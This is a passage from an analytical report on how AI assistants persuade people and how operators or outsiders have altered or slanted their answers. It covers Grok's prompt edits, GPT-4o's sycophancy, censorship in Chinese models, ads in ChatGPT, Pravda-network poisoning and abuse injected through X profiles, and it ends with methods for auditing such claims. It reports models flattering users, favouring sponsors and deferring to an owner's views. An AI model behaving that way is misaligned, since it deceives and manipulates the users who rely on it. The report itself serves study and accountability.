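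The same instruction, to use information, made models less accurate. An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of two professionals, judged 81% of claims accurate across all the experiments. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people by 15.9 points, and almost 30% of the claims they made were inaccurate.

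The errors don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims but became no more convincing. A model pressed for more and more facts apparently starts to run out of good ones. An operator who wanted to steer people could therefore restrict an assistant to true claims and probably lose little influence, as long as enough true claims favoured the operator's side. Fact-checking would be less likely to catch this than steering that relied on false claims.

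### How to read a shift of a few points

A shift of 9.4 points on an attitude scale doesn't mean that 9.4% of people changed sides. Suppose ten people rate a proposal to restrict strikes from 0 to 100, and that anyone above 50 would vote for it. Their average rises by four points in each of these invented outcomes:

| Outcome | The ten scores | Average | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 5, 15, 25, 35, 45, 55, 65, 75, 85, 95 | 50 | 5 |
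| Everyone moves 4 points | 9, 19, 29, 39, 49, 59, 69, 79, 89, 99 | 54 | 5 |
| One person moves 40 points | 5, 15, 25, 35, 85, 55, 65, 75, 85, 95 | 54 | 6 |
| Two people move 20 points each | 5, 15, 25, 55, 65, 55, 65, 75, 85, 95 | 54 | 7 |

The same average shift in views can win zero, one or two votes out of ten, depending on whose views move, so the average can overstate or understate the political effect. Even a large shift may change no votes if most people are firmly on one side, and a small one may change many if a lot of people are near the middle.

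Voting also takes more effort than moving a slider. Some people who now score above 50 won't turn out, and others will choose a candidate on a different issue. A higher score is even weaker evidence of obedience than of a changed vote, because the person who moved from 45 to 85 may have heard a good argument and accepted it, as a reasonable person should.

### Against trained people, and for real money

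Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They paired 6,923 participants with either an AI system or a human persuader for typed conversations, without telling participants which they had. The first three of the four experiments measured attitudes to ten British policy questions and compared the results with those of a control group that had a non-political chat.

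| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with a tool that showed what the AI would have said | 9.7 |
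| AI systems | An instruction to provide information | About 13 |

The best-performing humans could win bonuses of up to £1,000, yet no individual's estimated effect matched the AI average. The AI's advantage seems to come from its speed and the length of its messages. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the humans', it did no better than the coached debaters.

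Among participants who began opposed to the position, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the kind of persuader. The average shift in this trial was about 13 points, but many more than 13 in 100 opponents changed sides. Some of them might have done so without any persuasion, since people near the midpoint don't always give the same answer twice.

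Participants' sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate. Labeling messages as AI-generated may not help either, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which such labels didn't make messages less persuasive.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus and the canvassers by 6.6, an average of about 21 pence and 7 pence more per person. The share of people who gave anything was six percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

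In the £97 lottery described earlier, an AI that only discussed giving had no detectable effect on donations. The AI in this experiment had instructions to raise money and succeeded. The difference supports the idea that pushing people to give matters, although participants here also had much less to give up, since they were deciding about £1 rather than £97.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two further experiments on behaviour with 14,779 people. AI raised the share of people signing a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. This is probably the closest anyone has come to measuring c, the chance that a changed recommendation changes what someone does. When an assistant openly argues for signing a petition, which takes a few seconds, c could be around one in five. The result is not evidence that one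 in five people would stay away from a strike.

The same experiments found no evidence that AI's effects on attitudes were correlated with its effects on behaviour. Trials that measure only attitudes, as most do, therefore can't be used to predict what people will do. An assistant might convince people without affecting how they act, or get them to act without having changed their minds.

### How much remains later

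In the first set of experiments, on what makes AI persuasive, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained when researchers followed up after a month with people who had talked to GPT-4o. In the study of expert persuaders, 2,782 participants answered the same attitude questions again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the true figure could plausibly be between 0.4 and 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

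Ten months after a conversation of about fourteen minutes, about 85% of its effect had gone. It is still remarkable that any remained, and this makes it harder to dismiss the original shift as politeness toward the researchers. The donation effect had also become undetectable when participants received another £1 about four and a half months later. Hackenburg and colleagues registered the main experiments in advance but not the follow-up, so the small remaining effect deserves some caution.

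For a campaign, the timing of a shift could matter more than how long it lasts, since a shift that mostly fades within a year is still useful in the week before an election. But it gives an operator little lasting influence over people who stop using the assistant.

### What these conditions leave out

Nearly all the participants were paid volunteers, and some experiments controlled how long they spent on the task. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), people had to stay on the page for at least 30 seconds and could talk to the chatbot for up to 500 seconds. At home, people can leave a political conversation when they get bored. Both large persuasion studies acknowledge that long political conversations may be hard to bring about outside a paid survey. An assistant that already answers people's questions about work and money can hold their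 attention more easily, but a user who asked about overtime pay would notice if it spent 15 minutes on immigration.

Participants also usually heard only one side and gave their opinion straight afterwards, before they could hear a reply from a friend, a newspaper or a rival assistant. In an election, both parties could use the same technology, and some of their effects would cancel out. A dominant assistant that steered people on personal matters would face less competition, because no opposing party campaigns on them.

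In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), chatbots that argued from political values shifted attitudes among 336 participants, but people with more extreme views sometimes seemed to hold them more firmly when the chatbot disagreed. The researchers drew this from reading the conversations and present it as a prediction to test. This pattern doesn't fit easily with the large share of opponents who changed sides in the British study, though someone can oppose a policy without holding an extreme view.

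Other features of the trials could make them underestimate the risk. Participants had no existing relationship with the AI persuaders, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within such a relationship can be unusually effective. A familiar assistant might have some of that advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues also observe that messages differ far more in how much contact people have with them than in how persuasive they are. A mild lean in an assistant that people consult every day could therefore matter more than a highly persuasive AI that few people use. The trials that come closest to testing such a lean are the smaller ones on covert influence.

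### Submission and repeated steering

Most of these trials measured an opinion, and a few measured a small act. The long follow-ups checked how much of an earlier conversation's effect remained, without adding another conversation. None of the trials steered the same people repeatedly over months, measured submission, or tested whether participants had stopped weighing such questions for themselves.

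*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* comes closest to testing repeated steering. Participants judged whether groups of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, saw a biased AI's answer, and could then change their own. Over 300 rounds, they changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed, and their own judgements became more biased. The experiment shows that people can absorb a bias through repetition. But the judgements were quick and had little at stake, and participants kept their original answer in most disagreements. The five-day trial of relationship advice described earlier lasted longer, but its assistant had no slant.

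Hackenburg and colleagues name repeated conversations as a subject for future research, since they may sustain or compound the effect of a single one. Suppose one conversation moves a person by 10 points and 40% of the shift remains a month later. If every monthly conversation adds another 10 points, the shift immediately after each one levels off near 16.7 points, where a month's fading removes as much as the next conversation adds. With daily conversations and the same rate of fading, the total would pass 300 points on a 100-point scale. The assumption that every conversation adds 10 points must therefore fail at some frequency between monthly and daily, and no trial has yet shown where.

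## Cases in which deployed assistants were altered or slanted

Companies regularly change how their assistants answer, and users, journalists and researchers have found that some of these changes slanted the answers. For each case, it helps to know what changed, who had the power to change it, who noticed, how long the change lasted, what the company admitted, and whether anyone measured an effect on users.

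### Grok and its instructions

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs Grok partly as an account on X, his social network. Anyone on X can tag the account with a question, and everyone can read the reply, so Grok's mistakes are much easier to notice than mistakes in a private chat.

In February 2025, someone at xAI edited Grok's system prompt to stop it from naming Elon Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. X users discovered the edit. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, it was in place only briefly, and xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee who had not fully absorbed xAI's culture. As in all the Grok episodes that follow, nobody seems to have measured whether the altered answers changed what users believed.

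The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that Grok's replies on the subject stayed softer than before the edit, even after it was removed. In tests that April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects fine-tuning or some other control that outsiders can't see, though routine retraining might have had the same effect. When someone called for xAI to disclose such controls too, xAI engineer Igor Babuschkin replied, "Good point".

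At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed Grok's prompt again. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes a statement in which xAI said the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. For a few hours, Grok added remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a far-right conspiracy theory that Musk has amplified, to answers on unrelated topics. When a baseball podcast asked for a player's statistics, Grok provided them and then added a passage about attacks on white farmers. Users noticed at once, and Aric Toler, a *New York Times* reporter, was the first to document the pattern.

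xAI called the change unauthorised and admitted that someone had circumvented its review process for prompt changes, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. If this account is right, one employee was able to alter the answers that everyone on X received, without a colleague's approval. The public has only xAI's word for it. X also appears to have deleted the replies in question, which removed much of the evidence that an outsider could have examined.

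The change may have affected other subjects. On 15 May, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, and by 21 May it was again relying on mainstream academic sources. The Decoder suggests that an instruction to be sceptical of mainstream narratives on one subject had also affected Grok's answers on the other. The evidence for that instruction is a prompt that Grok displayed, and xAI did not say whether the two episodes were connected.

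Grok's statements about its own instructions are weak evidence of what those instructions were. In May it told a user that its creators had instructed it to address white genocide, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. SpaceDaily also reports that in July Grok denied having instructions to consult Musk's opinions when AFP asked. Both answers may have been true, but a language model can produce a plausible account of its instructions whether or not it is accurate.

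### A deliberate tilt

The changes to Grok in summer 2025 are the clearest case of tuning, because Musk announced some of them himself. When Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he said he would "fix that by morning". WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that the new answer was low fertility rates, one of Musk's own concerns. xAI also instructed Grok to assume that some media information was biased and, by 6 July, to give "politically incorrect" answers. Users noticed the shift. Fortune (2025) describes a reply in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

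The *New York Times* then measured the shift by putting 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok through its programming interface, with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* reports that when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok with the 16 May prompt declined to answer "without neutral statistics". With a July prompt, it said that data suggested the left.

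By 11 July, the updates to Grok's prompts had moved more than half of its answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left, according to the *Times* passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version that xAI sells to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers. The comparison is good evidence that the prompts caused the tilt, since the reporters could swap one prompt for another and see what changed. It also shows that the method is imprecise, because xAI could change nearly every answer with a few sentences but couldn't move them all in the same direction.

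In the earlier arithmetic, *d* stood for the share of cases in which a tilt changes the recommendation. The *Times* test suggests that *d* can be large for political survey questions, where answers can easily shift slightly. The test gives no information about *c*, the chance that the user then acts differently.

xAI was also partly open about this slant. It published Grok's prompts from May onward, and by early 2026 Musk was advertising the slant. Fox News' *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* quotes his post that "Grok 4.20 is BASED" and an xAI spokesperson's claim that it was the only "non-woke" AI. Someone who chooses Grok for that reason knows roughly whose views it favors. But xAI also describes Grok as politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking", and few people who ask it about crime or taxes will have read its prompts on a site for programmers.

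### Two failures in one week

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI installed an update after which Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The behavior was easy for users to notice, and xAI says its staff noticed it the next morning. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the chatbot.

xAI apologised and gave an unusually detailed explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. The update had accidentally brought back old instructions, and xAI's engineers experimented to find out which lines were to blame. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, so Grok echoed extremists when it replied to them. The Decoder's account of the *Times* analysis blames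 the newer instruction to be politically incorrect, which xAI had added on purpose. On either account, a few sentences were enough to produce replies that xAI then had to apologise for.

A few days later, users found that Grok 4, a new version, sometimes searched X for Musk's opinion before giving its own. In *Grok*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) describes reproducing this on his first attempt. He asked which side Grok supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and demanded a one-word answer. Its visible reasoning showed that it searched for Musk's posts on the subject, and it then answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own past statements and answered "Palestine". Willison also asked whom "one" should support, and Grok gave a long comparison of both sides.

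Grok's system prompt didn't mention Musk. Willison's best guess was that the model had inferred that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so looked up his views when asked for its opinion. He thought there was a good chance this was unintended. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July and added a line telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. In AFP's tests, Grok referred to Musk on certain questions but didn't mention him in most cases.

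*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* apparently refers to this episode when it says that a deployed model consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. If Willison and xAI are right, nobody intended this behaviour, so it was not a secret loyalty. It was also hardly secret, since Grok showed the search to the user. But it suggests that a model can come to favour its owner without being instructed to, and a user who saw only the final answer, "Israel", would not have known where it came from.

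In November 2025, Grok began praising Musk extravagantly. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reports that it rated him fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and called him "the single greatest person in modern history". Musk said users had manipulated Grok with adversarial prompts, and xAI appeared to be deleting the posts within days. His explanation may be correct, since people do enjoy provoking chatbots into saying absurd things, but nobody outside xAI can check it without the prompts and the company's change records.

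### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

OpenAI's best-documented failure came in April 2025, when it updated ChatGPT's default model and made it markedly more sycophantic. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During training, OpenAI scores the model's replies with several reward signals, which measure things like correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and changed how the model handled memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal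 that had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI finished rolling out an update to ChatGPT on Friday 25 April 2025. Before the launch, some of the company's expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in a comparison test seemed to like it. OpenAI's launch process had no evaluation for sycophancy. Users soon reported that ChatGPT was endorsing delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI edited the system prompt late on Sunday to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day.

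OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. Afterwards it disclosed more than xAI usually has, including that it had overruled the testers' doubts. It promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, and acknowledged the responsibility that comes with "so many people depending on a single system for guidance".

It published no measurement of how the flattery affected users' decisions. The only figures it mentions on users' reactions predate the launch and favoured the new version. In the Claude transcripts described earlier, people also gave higher ratings to conversations that could distort their judgement. A company that relies on user ratings may therefore see higher scores after a change that makes its assistant's advice worse.

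The sycophancy episode shows how quickly one company can alter the advice that hundreds of millions of people receive, although sycophancy is not steering. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch.

### Assistants under Chinese content rules

Unlike the Grok and ChatGPT episodes, which lasted hours, days or weeks, China's restrictions on what assistants may tell people are permanent. Since 2023, the government has required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and to keep out content that it regards as subversive. Each company decides how to implement these limits, through training data, fine-tuning, filters or instructions.

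The evidence on Chinese models comes from researchers who compared them with other models, since there was no sudden change for users to notice. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 political questions to models developed in China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused substantially more often, gave shorter answers and were more often inaccurate. The gaps were smaller on less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't simply worse in general. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but a model's origin mattered more than the language of the question.

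Pan and Xu caution that their comparison doesn't prove that regulation caused the difference. Models from China may also have learned from text the state had already censored, in which case a company could produce a slanted assistant without doing anything further. Some refusals also have an innocent explanation. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Chinese companies' models refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about figures from other regions, but that some apparent refusals were statements that the model didn't know the person.

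*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that the four Chinese models it tested deflected the question in 23% of their political answers in Chinese and 2% in English, by hedging heavily or sending the user to official channels. An audit that counted only explicit refusals would have missed this. Users are also less likely to notice a deflection than an outright refusal, which at least shows them that something is missing. If a warehouse worker in China asked how to organise a strike, a deflection might direct her to the state-run union, and she could easily take this for ordinary helpful advice.

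Models from other countries also show slant of some kind. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people and judged how favourable each description was. The judgements differed between models from Arabic-speaking countries, China, Russia and the West, and American models also differed among themselves on progressive values. Such differences can arise from the training text alone, without deliberate slanting, whereas the Chinese government has published its demands.

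Government rules also weaken the protection that competition offers. Someone who distrusts one Chinese assistant can ask another, but the companies behind both must follow the same rules. The slant these rules produce is the most lasting of those described here, but its effects on users are largely unknown because the comparisons of models did not measure them.

### Advertisements beside the answers

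OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for logged-in adults in the United States who used the free version or Go, a cheap subscription. By August it had launched them in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) states that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, that they are labelled and kept visually separate, and that advertisers can't see anyone's conversations. OpenAI uses the topic of the conversation, past chats and past reactions to advertisements to choose which one to show. During the test, it barred advertisements from appearing near sensitive topics such as health and politics, but it is unclear whether that covers a question about a strike.

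Other operators set different limits on advertising. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) collected the companies' official statements as of May 2026. Google allows advertisements above, below and, in some countries, within AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results. Meta may use people's conversations with its AI to personalise advertisements across its platforms. The paper found no publicly documented system in which advertisers openly bid to have sponsored content inserted into the text of an answer.

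The known change is to what appears around the answer, and the operators announced it. Nobody has shown that an advertiser's money has altered ChatGPT's advice. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026), written just before the test began, reports that many users suspect it has. Their suspicion isn't evidence of paid placement, since an assistant may recommend a famous brand simply because the brand appears often in its training data. But paid placement would be technically easy. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) cites an experiment in which most of 23 models, when gently told to favour a sponsor, recommended the sponsor's flight even though it cost about twice as much.

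OpenAI reported in March that the advertisements had not affected its measures of consumer trust. That is the only effect on users it has described, and trust would be a poor test for hidden influence. In the trial of covert advertising described earlier, participants rated a chatbot that advertised products in its replies without labelling them as the most credible.

The main risk is probably how incentives develop. Schneier on Security argues that advertising will lead AI companies to profit from manipulating users, as it did with search engines, and notes that Google's paid results have at times been hard to tell from ordinary ones. A company that earns money from clicks has a reason to gradually weaken the separation between paid and ordinary results, but also a reason to keep it, since users can leave for an assistant they trust more.

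### Text that outsiders plant

Some people without access to the company try to alter an assistant's answers by publishing large numbers of web pages, hoping a model will absorb some of them.

The best-known attempt is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages and attract few human readers. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March 2025 that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims spread by the network in about a third of its tests. Researchers disputed this later that year in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. In their tests of four chatbots, about 5% of replies repeated such claims and 8% referred to the network's sites.

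The estimates differ partly because the testers asked different things. NewsGuard started from false claims that it already knew the network had spread, and some of its questions assumed the claim was true or asked the chatbot to write it up. The later study found that chatbots cited the network mostly on obscure subjects that few reliable sources had covered. Neither figure shows how often ordinary users get propaganda, because neither test sampled the questions people really ask. A chatbot that repeats a claim also may not have got it from the network, since the same claims circulate elsewhere. The network could still affect answers about local or very recent events, where users would be least able to spot an error. Both teams tested only chatbots, so they did not measure the effect on readers.

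A joke had a similar effect on Grok. After the Hitler episode, Grok 4 sometimes gave its surname as "MechaHitler" when people asked. It had no surname, so it searched the web and found posts about the scandal. Willison (2025) reports that xAI responded by telling Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity. If enough people repeat a phrase, an assistant that searches the web may return it as fact, even if nobody planned this.

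In August 2026, users exploited the text of X profiles to make Grok post abuse about Musk, according to IBTimes UK (2026). Account owners can edit their profile text freely, so the users didn't need to break into any system. The abuse was easy to notice, as its writers presumably wanted, but someone using the same weakness to change a recommendation would have had reason to hide it.

### Sorting the cases

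None of these cases clearly belongs to the fabricated category. Companies have credited AI with work that people did. In April 2025, for example, US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with misleading investors. They alleged that contractors had manually completed purchases that the company attributed to AI. But no well-known case involves people secretly writing an assistant's advice to the public. Doing this on a large scale would be impractical, since ChatGPT's users send far more messages than any staff could answer. Someone could do it for a few chosen users, and that would be much harder to discover.

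Passing off one model's text as another's is far easier. In October 2026, Musk said that Grok Bot would use Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and other companies' image and music generators (Constantin, 2026, *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*). Someone reading a reply under Grok's name might then be reading text written by Claude. Musk announced this, so it is at most a borderline case, but an operator could make the same substitution without telling anyone.

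The other cases are easier to sort, though several classifications depend on the operator's own account.

| Case | Most likely category | Evidence that could change this |
|---|---|---|
| Grok shields Musk and Trump, February 2025 | Manipulated, according to xAI | Proof that a manager approved the edit, which would make it tuned |
| Grok on South Africa, May 2025 | Manipulated, according to xAI | The same |
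| Grok's "politically incorrect" prompts, summer 2025 | Tuned | Little, since xAI published the prompts |
| Grok praises Hitler, July 2025 | Unintended | Signs that xAI had seen such replies in testing and released the update anyway |
| Grok looks up Musk's views, July 2025 | Unintended | Training examples that rewarded agreement with Musk |
| Grok flatters Musk, November 2025 | Unclear | The users' prompts and xAI's change records |
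| GPT-4o flatters users, April 2025 | Unintended | Internal messages showing that OpenAI wanted the flattery |
| Chinese models avoid political questions | Mostly tuned | Evidence that censored training text explains the gap |
| Advertisements in ChatGPT, 2026 | No altered answers shown | Answers that favour advertisers once they start paying |
| Pravda network | Attempted manipulation | Proof that its pages changed particular answers |
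| Abuse through X profiles, August 2026 | Manipulated | Little |

The two cases that xAI blamed on individual employees matter most here. An operator caught slanting its assistant has a motive to blame a rogue employee, and an operator that really had one would give the same explanation. In the February case, xAI's claim would be more convincing if Grok's answers had returned to normal after the edit was removed.

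### Why the known cases are mostly clumsy

These cases establish that one edit can change a whole service's answers within hours and that at least one operator has deliberately tilted its assistant's political answers. The argument about a single adviser depends on both points. The cases are a much worse guide to how often this happens, because people can report only the changes they notice.

The changes that outsiders noticed were obvious. Grok brought up South Africa in a public reply to a question about baseball, where journalists could collect examples. ChatGPT praised bad ideas so warmly that users shared its replies. If the employee who edited Grok's prompt in May had instructed it to mention South Africa only when someone asked about the country, the change might have lasted for months. An operator that slightly altered its assistant's private advice about wages would leave even less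 evidence for outsiders to find.

*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) found that some assistants changed their answers depending on the user's politics. It used 7,500 scripted conversations with six companies' systems. In each, the user revealed a randomly assigned political identity in small talk, then asked for the system's view on a topic such as abortion and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's system agreed with whoever was asking and Google's refused everyone. Claude refused nearly all users but answered 35% of the strongly conservative ones, without taking their side. Grok moved toward conservative users and gave liberals centrist answers.

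Timoneda also compared two versions of Grok. On abortion, Grok 3 accommodated both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. The system's average position stayed the same, so a standard test of political bias would have missed the change. No user could have spotted it either, because each sees only the answers to their own questions. Timoneda can't tell whether xAI intended the change, since training, instructions and filters could each produce the same pattern.

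The list of known cases may also be unfair to xAI. Journalists watch Musk closely, Grok answers in public, and xAI has published its prompts, so its failures are better documented than those of companies that publish less. This attention probably also leads people to suspect intent behind some ordinary faults, as may have happened when Grok looked up Musk's opinions. The number of Grok stories is therefore weak evidence of whether xAI alters its assistant more than its rivals alter theirs.

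None of the cases shows that a population became more submissive. Nobody followed the users of Grok or ChatGPT to find out whether they deferred more afterwards. The recorded reactions come from people who noticed the changes, and they mocked the answers, complained about them and often got the change reversed. China would be the most natural place to look for a lasting effect, because its restrictions are permanent and cover every domestic assistant. But people there also live with a censored press and search engines, and can face punishment for dissent, so a researcher who found them unusually deferential would struggle to tell how much the assistants contributed.

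## How a claim of steering could be tested

Suppose someone accuses the company that runs a popular AI assistant of steering its users toward submission, and publishes ten transcripts as evidence. In one, the assistant tells a warehouse worker that her manager knows best and that she should go in on Monday. In others, it tells a tenant to stop complaining to the landlord and a student to accept whatever the school decides.

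The case is invented, but a real accusation of this kind would have to establish the same five things.

| What must be true | Evidence for it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The transcripts are real | They match the operator's logs or carry valid signatures | The logs for those conversations contain different text |
| The named model wrote them | The same version gives similar answers to other people | Many fresh attempts produce nothing similar, or the replies fit another model better |
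| They are typical | A random sample of conversations contains many more | A large random sample contains almost none |
| The lean is deliberate | Training data, instructions or internal messages call for it | Complete records show no such aim, and rival models lean the same way |
| It moved people | People who receive the leaning version at random act differently | A large trial finds no meaningful difference |

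Even if one step of the accusation fails, a lesser complaint can still be valid. If the transcripts are real and typical but nobody planned the slant, the assistant still has a slant that the company should fix. If somebody planned it but no user acted on it, the company tried to steer people and failed.

### Checking who wrote the text

A screenshot is weak evidence because anyone can edit the text of a web page in their browser before capturing it. Even a genuine screenshot can mislead if it leaves out an earlier message, such as a request to play a stern sergeant. An investigator needs the whole conversation, including any custom instructions and stored memories that the assistant received.

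The most direct check is to compare the transcript with the operator's logs, if the operator records each reply as the model generates it. A match shows that the publisher did not forge the transcript. If the user's screen showed something other than what the model generated, the output was fabricated. But the accused company keeps these logs, and outsiders can see them only with its permission or under a law that grants access.

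Signed records would reduce the need to trust the company. A digital signature is a code that a server computes from a text and a secret key. Anyone can check it with a matching public key, and the check fails if even one word has been changed. If the company signed every reply together with the time and the model version, the publisher could prove that the ten transcripts came from the company's server, even after the company had deleted its copies. Signed replies would have helped when X apparently deleted Grok's replies about South Africa.

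OpenAI already does this for pictures. Its *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes signed data that travels with an image, an invisible watermark that can survive a screenshot, and a preview of a public site where anyone can check for both. It describes nothing similar for the text of conversations. Signatures on text would show who issued the words but not whether an AI wrote them, because a company could sign words that a person had written.

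Other people can try to reproduce the replies. An assistant's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a single mild answer is weak evidence. But if the assistant urged obedience in three answers out of ten, the chance that none of twenty fresh attempts would do so is less than one in a thousand. Repeated failure to reproduce the replies would be strong evidence against the publisher's claim, provided the testers used the same version of the assistant with the same instructions and memories.

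A reply from the company's server may come from a different model than the one the company declares. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a formal hypothesis test for this. The auditor assumes that the deployed model behaves exactly like the declared one, then checks whether its answers would be too unlikely under that assumption. The auditor's questions should look like ordinary traffic, because a dishonest provider that recognised the audit could have the declared model answer it.

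Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, used a similar method with trivial questions, such as asking for a random number between 1 and 100 or the name of a colour. Language models are bad at answering randomly, and each tends towards different answers, so the pattern of answers works as a fingerprint. Bruckner collected fingerprints from 165 models in four languages for less than $35. An auditor can compare the fingerprint of the model being tested with one from a trusted copy. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the test rejected 7.3% of genuine matches and accepted 7.3% of non-matches. With only about 120 short queries, the error rate was 10.6%.

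These errors are small enough to justify an inquiry and too large to settle one. Other research gives further reasons for caution:

- *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that one statistical test usually failed to notice when a provider had replaced a small model with a compressed copy, and that differences in the software running a model could produce false results.
- *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns that finding no difference doesn't certify that a model is genuine, because the test covers only the answers in the sample.
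- *API-TAIL* (2026) cites work showing that a provider can fake a fingerprint.

All these methods also need a reference copy that the auditor trusts. This requirement is reasonable when the suspect is a reseller, because the auditor can compare its answers with the developer's, but a developer under suspicion would be supplying its own reference. A fingerprint describes a service's general behaviour, so it would miss an operator who had people write replies for a few chosen users. For those users, the logs are the only good evidence.

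### Comparing versions over time

If an intruder or a rogue employee tampered with the assistant, its answers changed at some moment, and an investigator can look for a matching entry in the company's version records. To be useful, the records would need to list which model, system prompt and search settings were in use at each hour, who changed them, and who approved the change. An investigator could use such records to check xAI's account of the change to Grok's prompt in May 2025. If the records contained no change, the investigator would have to look for another cause, such as a web page the assistant had started to retrieve.

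Outsiders can keep their own partial record by asking the assistant the same questions every day. They have to start before the suspected change, or they will have no earlier answers to compare with. Asking each question with web search on and off helps locate the cause. A lean that appears only when search is on probably comes from retrieved pages, which someone may have planted.

Small changes are hard to separate from chance. Suppose each answer either encourages a worker to join a strike or encourages her to stay at work, and the old version does each half the time. The number of answers needed from each version is roughly

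n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of answers that favour staying at work under the old and new versions. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if nothing has changed, the test will raise a false alarm one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test will detect a real change of the stated size four times in five. For a change from 50% to 52%:

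n = 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2496) / 0.0004 ≈ 9,800

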